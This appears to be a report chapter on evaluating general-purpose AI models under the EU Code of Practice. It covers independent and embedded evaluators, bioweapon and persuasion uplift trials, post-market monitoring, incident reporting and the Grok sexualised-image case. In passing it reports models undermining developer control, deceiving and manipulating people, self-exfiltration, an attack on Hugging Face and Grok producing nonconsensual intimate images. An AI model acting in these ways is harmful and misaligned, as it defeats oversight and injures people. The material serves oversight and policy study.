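A company has an interest in finding its own model safe. Appendix 3.5 of the Code therefore requires it to have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The external evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

The company must give them the resources required by Appendix 3.4 for any test team, including enough computing power, help from engineers, earlier test results, and access to the model's reasoning and internal calculations where the test needs it. Engineering help matters because a software bug can make a model look less capable than it is. The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but as an example rather than a minimum. It also doesn't define "adequate" access, so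 a company that wants to move quickly could argue for less time or more limited access.

Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without express permission. Otherwise they could learn what the test contains and train the model to pass it.

Under one of two exemptions, a company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The company must foresee no materially different scenario. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and nothing else about it may suggest a materially greater risk. A smaller and cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship that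 is better at hacking than its predecessor could not, at least for cyber offence.

The other exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The company must start its search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evidence as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption makes sense in a field with few specialists, but it is easier to abuse than the first because the company itself judges who is qualified.

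### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office has begun to narrow that discretion. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, invited specialists to discuss how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The Office chose 20 organisations for their experience in testing models or their published work on governance, and experts from 19 of them took part in an online workshop on 15 July.

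At the workshop, the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants mostly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office answered them in the report, which it describes as its current view and open to change.

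Financial independence is the hardest part to define. Testing an advanced model is expensive, and the developer is often the only party willing to pay. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one company has a reason to avoid offending it, even if no contract ties payment to the result. A public score could at least make this financial dependence visible. It would also help the AI Office judge how seriously a company had searched when it says it found no qualified evaluator.

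The scores would not apply to the Scientific Panel or to the experts whom the Commission can appoint to carry out its own evaluations under the Act, because the June call excludes them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested nearly finished models through an online connection. The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a weakness in this arrangement, because they happened inside companies, long before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. For instance, an outside test can't show whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system.

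In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work within the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already do this in nuclear power, banking and food production. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were the first trial in advanced AI. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

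In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies have reason to be careful about how they do this, because someone who knows how a safeguard works can help others defeat it, and staff who move between rival companies could take secrets with them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, supports secure outside assessment "where appropriate". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic sees embedded evaluators as a solution, since they can examine this confidential information and publish their conclusions. It has begun giving such access to METR, and also works with the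 biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators may accidentally see secrets, and that developers may fear reputational damage or legal trouble if evaluators discover wrongdoing. They suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take home, and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures address theft and leaks fairly well, but they are less suited to the fear of embarrassment, because the public may need to know about a finding that embarrasses a company.

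Evaluators worry that companies will call them embedded evaluators without giving them enough access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for independence, several evaluators with different expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access that a company gives its own senior risk assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

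OpenAI's first programme of embedded assessments shows how far the company and outside evaluators still differ. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

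*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms. The table compares some of them with the conditions in the open letter.

| Subject | What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for | What OpenAI has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Models and data | The access of senior staff who assess similar risks | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
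| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Apollo Research can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Publication | Release of findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
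| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can contact a board committee and will give it the full report |
| Payment | Never dependent on the findings | Transluce accepts none, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

The rule on internal models is the most damaging. Evaluators began working inside companies largely because some dangers arise before release, yet the public may not learn what Transluce finds in a model that OpenAI has not released. The board committee will learn of these findings, but that helps only if it acts on them. Transluce and Apollo may at least say publicly when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

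Evaluators' limited access to staff has drawn the sharpest criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

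The four also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers so they can make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator should give it less weight as an independent check. He welcomes the programme overall because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what the company promised in September.

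Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would get any relevant information they requested unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. These rules would be hard to enforce through private contracts, because the company can decline to renew them.

The AI Office may supply a public standard. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces an online workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. The questions include who should assess the evaluators, what access suits each kind of assessment, how long a company may delay publication, whether individual evaluators should rotate, and which systemic risks embedded evaluators are best placed to assess. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, where outsiders could see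 little before. Fake intimate images and election falsehoods mostly reach the public through finished products, and evaluators can test for many of them from outside the company.

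## Controlled experiments with people

Red teaming can show that a model is able to write a plan for growing a virus, but not whether anyone could follow the plan or whether the reader could have found the same steps in a textbook. Similarly, graders may find a model's argument for a tax cut convincing even if it doesn't change the opinions of voters who read it.

Randomised experiments measure what people do with and without the model. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the two conditions, then compare the groups' results. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the model. The Code lists "human uplift studies" among the kinds of test developers can use, but does not require them.

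### Measuring uplift

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measure uplift against what non-experts can do with public tools alone. Researchers can express it in two ways:

difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

If 15% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Either number can mislead on its own. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but adds less than one success per hundred attempts, while a rise from 40% to 50% is only a factor of 1.25 but adds ten successes.

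The choice also matters when a developer applies an experiment's results to the real world. Suppose real attackers, who have to find their own materials, succeed 1% of the time without the model. If the ratio of 1.5 carries over, the model raises their success rate to 1.5%. If the difference of 5 points carries over, the rate becomes 6%. The experiment can't show which one carries over, so the developer has to argue for one.

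Small effects require many participants. By the usual standards, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 15% against 10%, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683

The factor 7.85 comes from the two standards. Slightly more exact methods give about 690 people per group, or 1,380 in all. For an uplift of 2.5 points, the trial would need about 2,500 people per group.

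### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller or shorter. In one of them, a pilot called *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), volunteers tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

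Hong's participants came to a laboratory for four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use only the internet, while the 77 in the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also included useless ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

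The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table compares the result with what the researchers had assumed when planning the trial and with what biology experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption, core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 |
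| Forecast, core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Result, core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |
| Result, growing cells only | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.2 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without models and four with them. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Active Site, which ran the trial, is suitably cautious in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concluding that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

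Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. If the models made no difference to growing cells, a gap as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help raises success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance.

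The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The participants earned an hourly wage, could not study at home, and worked alone. An attacker might spend a year on the project, recruit a trained friend, and practise every evening. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find or build.

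Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the common view that "tacit knowledge", practical skill learned by doing and watching, protects against misuse even when the written instructions are good. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that it is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for people without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

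Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an epidemic by the same factor, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

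### Answers and plans on paper

Most other biology trials test only written work, which is cheaper and safer, and some find much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, the novices with AI also did better than experts who had worked without it.

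The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The trial therefore partly measures how well people pass on a model's answer, and giving a correct answer falls far short of carrying out a working experiment. The design was also weaker than Hong's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, and the researchers could not completely rule out that some used AI when they were supposed to work without it. Still, the effect is hard to dismiss as chance, because the lower end of its interval is 2.63.

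The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial of this kind. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. More companies now publish such trials. Three examples differ in almost every respect: one that Amazon ran on an unreleased model, reported by Gupta and colleagues; one in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview; and one in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

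| Trial | Participants | Comparison | What graders looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training in the field, across four types of weapon | Internet search | Accuracy, completeness and likely success of an attack plan |
| Anthropic | 28 PhD-level biologists, in groups of 6 to 12 | Internet alone, and an earlier model | Errors that would make a protocol for recovering a virus fail |
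| Reflection | A small number of novices | Another company's model, Kimi K3 | 14 elements that a workable protocol needs |

Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The chemical plans did not improve enough to count, even though experts rated the model's chemical instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, a result that would have flagged a risk in a test of the text alone.

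Amazon's strict standard reduces the risk of false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real effect, particularly with only about 45 people per domain using the model from the start. The company then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the experts had to estimate whether they would have worked.

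Anthropic graded its participants on 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. People using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The model clearly improved the work of trained biologists, but a single fatal mistake ruins an experiment, so making fewer may not change whether it succeeds.

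Reflection concluded that neither its own model, Beam, nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help. Its trial can't support that conclusion, because every participant had access to a model. The result would look the same if both models helped a great deal and by the same amount. The comparison is useful for the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models people can already get. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical significance.

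Some newer reports don't compare people who used a model with people who didn't. In Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, five biologists paired with AI specialists designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists in plant disease from the generalists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the report describes no group that tried it without one. Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for that comparison. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models grew less convinced over the weeks that the models helped, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

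Another trial with novices would change little for Anthropic, because it already assumes that its best models can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards. MCNAIR, in an outside review, still urges the company to scale up its tests with people to find out whether models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. OpenAI has added automated tests that address similar questions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it runs a simulated laboratory. These tests measure the model's own ability, which matters more as models do more of the work themselves, but they don't measure how much the model helps a person.

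### Why null results age quickly

A trial that finds no effect applies only to the models, people and period it studied. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. A company that releases a new model every few months can't repeat such a trial for each one.

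Knowing the reason for a null result helps predict how long the result will hold. If the participants failed because the model's advice was wrong, the next model may remove the obstacle, whereas better advice in writing will change little if their hands were unsteady. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out why they failed.

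In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a collection, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method. The success rate at the laboratory bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

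Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which matters for beginners. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift. However, 17 of the 29 still failed with the right ingredients and method, and those who chose correctly may have been more capable anyway.

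The comparison group goes out of date too. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, to create an internet-only group. Few people now work that way, and someone denied the newest model can usually turn to a slightly older one. The effect of having any AI may therefore keep growing while the effect of one more release shrinks. A developer should say which effect it has measured.

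Findings of harm stay valid longer, since new models rarely lose abilities their predecessors had. A developer can reverse such a finding with safeguards, as Amazon did, but the reversal lasts only as long as the safeguards work.

### Comparing developers under the AI Act

The AI Office cannot easily interpret these trials when it reads developers' reports, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and the current rules leave them considerable discretion over all three. If Anthropic reports 4.3 fatal mistakes per protocol and Reflection reports no material uplift over Kimi K3, the office cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

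GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift. The format would be most useful if it required every company to state who took part, what the comparison group could use, how many people in each group succeeded, and how uncertain the result is. GovAI also wants companies to specify a response to each level of capability, so that a test result has a predictable consequence. Some of its nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

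The report identifies a gap in the evaluation of "trusted access" programmes, through which companies give approved users, such as professional biologists, capabilities that they withhold from the public. Developers have mostly evaluated the public versions of their models and have examined these programmes less consistently. Trials with novices are a poor guide to the programmes' risks, because approved users are likely to be trained scientists who can spot a model's mistakes, and they face fewer safeguards. There are fewer of them, and the company knows who they are, but a dishonest member or someone using a stolen account could do more damage than an anonymous beginner. GovAI makes evaluating these programmes one of its five priorities. It also wants companies to monitor biological risks after release and to report how well their safeguards withstand misuse.

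### Political persuasion

Experiments on persuasion are much easier to run at scale, because a participant needs only a computer and a few minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people, across 707 political issues, to find out what makes a model persuasive. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person mattered less.

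These percentages are relative increases, so if an ordinary version of a model moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% boost would bring the effect to about 12 points. The finding is a problem for developers because someone who can retrain a model may make it considerably more persuasive than the version they tested.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. The persuasive versions worked by giving more information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that asks only for the most convincing chatbot may therefore spread falsehoods without intending to. False content is not itself a specified risk, but this finding connects it to the specified risk of harmful manipulation.

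Lin and colleagues reported related experiments in *Nature* the same month, with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Their chatbots changed support for candidates more than video advertisements usually do, mostly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong.

All these participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned how many people would keep up such conversations outside a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion on 3,160 American voters who used a specially built assistant for their everyday questions.

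After the participants had used the assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. Over the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

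The table gives the effects with their 95% intervals. A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically lie from the average. For the second row, the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
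| Change in the imaginary vote | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. Although the researchers had picked the topic because it relates to jobs, money and AI, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention it after five weeks. The researchers then put economic news and suggested questions on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If the effect came only from the other 60%, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks therefore seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument, even when people see them.

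This is reassuring about the prolonged, hidden influence that the Code emphasises in its definition of harmful manipulation. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. But before an election, many voters may start one themselves by asking a chatbot which party has the better tax plan. If the model is biased, they would then be having the kind of conversation that changed opinions most.

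A small average effect can also matter across a population. In a referendum with 40 million voters, one percentage point is 400,000 votes. The interval for that estimate includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that hidden persuasion would win any votes, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to swing a close result. In a real campaign, opponents' chatbots might also cancel the effect.

Persuasion can last for weeks. In a separate test during the same study, the assistant praised social media to people the researchers had paid to discuss it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. None of these experiments tested a network of false accounts on social media, where people see many short messages from apparent strangers and can scroll past them.

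### Loneliness and dependence

The Code lists damage to public mental health among its examples of possible systemic risks. The people at risk are the model's own users, and the harm may build up over months of conversation.

OpenAI and MIT ran one of the largest randomised trials, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, other matters or whatever they liked. They measured participants' loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), emotional dependence and problematic use (each on a scale from 1 to 5), and how much participants socialised with other people.

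*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews a four-week trial in which people who spent more time with a chatbot tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to depend on it more. According to the paper, these associations were small. They don't show that the chatbot caused the loneliness, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. No group went without the chatbot, so a change over the four weeks could have happened anyway.

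The companion study did include such a group. Its 183 participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it influenced their relationships more, but this too is only an association, because they weren't assigned to see it that way.

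Ten minutes a day for three weeks is light use compared with talking to a chatbot for hours every night. The two results are compatible with chatbots doing little harm to most people and serious harm to a few, because an average can stay the same while some people improve and others get much worse. Researchers also can't ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot they suspect of making things worse.

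Existing trials are far too small to detect rare and severe outcomes like those at issue in lawsuits over self-harm. If long conversations with a chatbot contributed to a mental-health crisis in one user out of 10,000 each month, a product with 100 million users would have 10,000 cases a month, but a month-long trial with 1,000 users would have about a 90% chance of recording none.

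## What is observed once models are in use

Once a model has millions of users, its developer can find harms that are too rare for a trial to detect, if it knows how to look for them. The developer also learns what people ask the model to do, which testers can only guess beforehand. But because users are not randomly assigned to the model, it is hard to tell which harms the model caused.

### What developers have to watch

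Measure 3.5 of the Code requires "post-market monitoring", which Samwald and colleagues define as lasting from when a company places a model on the market until the company retires it. The company must look for evidence that a risk it judged acceptable is no longer acceptable, and that its report to the AI Office needs an update. If the company builds its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must also monitor the model inside those products.

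The measure gives 11 examples of methods. A company has to take them into account but does not have to use every one.

The most direct method is usage analysis, in which a program searches the model's inputs and outputs for patterns of misuse while protecting users' privacy. For example, it might count daily requests to alter photographs of people. The totals would show a sudden rise even if no employee read the requests.

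Logs rarely show what people do with a model's output. Someone who asks for a fake image may delete it or send it to a whole school. The Code therefore also suggests feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels and frequent conversations with affected groups. These are especially important for intimate images, because the person pictured is often not a customer and may never have used the product.

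In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. The payments attract skilled people, but they search for whatever the company pays for. A bounty for getting a model to give instructions on making weapons will probably reveal little about whether it can be used to make fake nudes.

Companies can also look for signs of misuse in software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may have no other way to see misuse, because it receives no logs from other people's computers.

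Finally, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning that either version writes out before it answers. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. It also may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The company does not have to give this access if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

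### Serious incidents and near misses

When a model has led to serious harm, directly or indirectly, Commitment 9 requires the company to report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm | Days to the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 |
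| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The deadlines depend more on how fast a harm can spread than on how serious it is, since a company gets twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach.

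The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of the resolution. To encourage candour, the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, a model might break into a hospital's network, and an engineer might cut the connection before any system fails. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, but a company may have to update its report on the model because of one. After a serious incident, the company must also report any related near misses that its monitoring detected.

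Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. If one incident in 50 causes serious harm, a company that investigates the near misses has dozens of chances to fix a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But this depends on companies noticing incidents and reporting them, and OpenAI's failure to report its models' contact with RubyGems suggests that some will not.

### The Grok case

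The clearest example of harmful content at scale comes from xAI's chatbot Grok, which has an account on X where it publicly answers questions that users post. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* dates the launch of a new image feature on the account to 29 December 2025. The feature let users ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok posted the result publicly. An AFP story carried by LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests.

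Simple, direct requests were enough, and users did not have to trick the model, according to *Grok Unleashed Updated* by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates the algorithms of large platforms.

Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, a 14-fold increase over a period of the same length. Some of the women pictured were famous, and others were ordinary X users. One of the women wrote to Grok, "I didn't give you my permission."

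#### How many images

Three groups estimated how much of this output was sexual. AI Forensics studied the first days in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, covered the peak.

| Study | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
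| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which implies 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% were sexualised, which implies 3 million out of 4.6 million; 101 showed children, which implies about 23,000 |

Chance explains very little of the difference between 1.8 and 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. The 95% margin of error for that share is:

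1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

For 4.6 million images, this amounts to about 30,000 either way. The two totals differ mainly because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a cautious estimate. CCDH also counted men and children, and classed any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on 101 images. Allowing for chance, the expected count in such a sample is between about 82 and 123, which gives a total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is near the middle of that range. CCDH also counted sexualised images of people who looked like children, and a court might not consider all of them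 illegal.

Mistakes in sorting the images could affect the results more than chance. All three groups used AI models for the first pass. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes that CCDH combined its AI with manual review, and the New York Times checked a selection by hand. If CCDH had wrongly counted one in 1,000 of the other images as a sexualised child, 20 of its 101 cases would be errors. It could also have missed some teenagers whom the software classified as adults. Bouchaud's figure of 2% is higher partly because it includes 18-year-olds and young people in ordinary clothes. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini model estimated the ages of the people in the images.

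The totals don't measure how many intimate images were made without consent, because the researchers classified what a picture showed, which doesn't reveal whether the person in it had agreed or even exists. The totals also exclude images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, since the researchers counted only what Grok posted publicly on X. The evidence supports an estimate of millions of sexualised images, and probably tens of thousands of sexualised images of children, on one platform in under two weeks. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were generally more explicit than a bikini picture, but the forum had taken years to collect them.

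#### What xAI changed

X's first statement focused on child abuse material and neglected intimate images of adults, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Between 7 and 8 January, while the images were still spreading, Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features.

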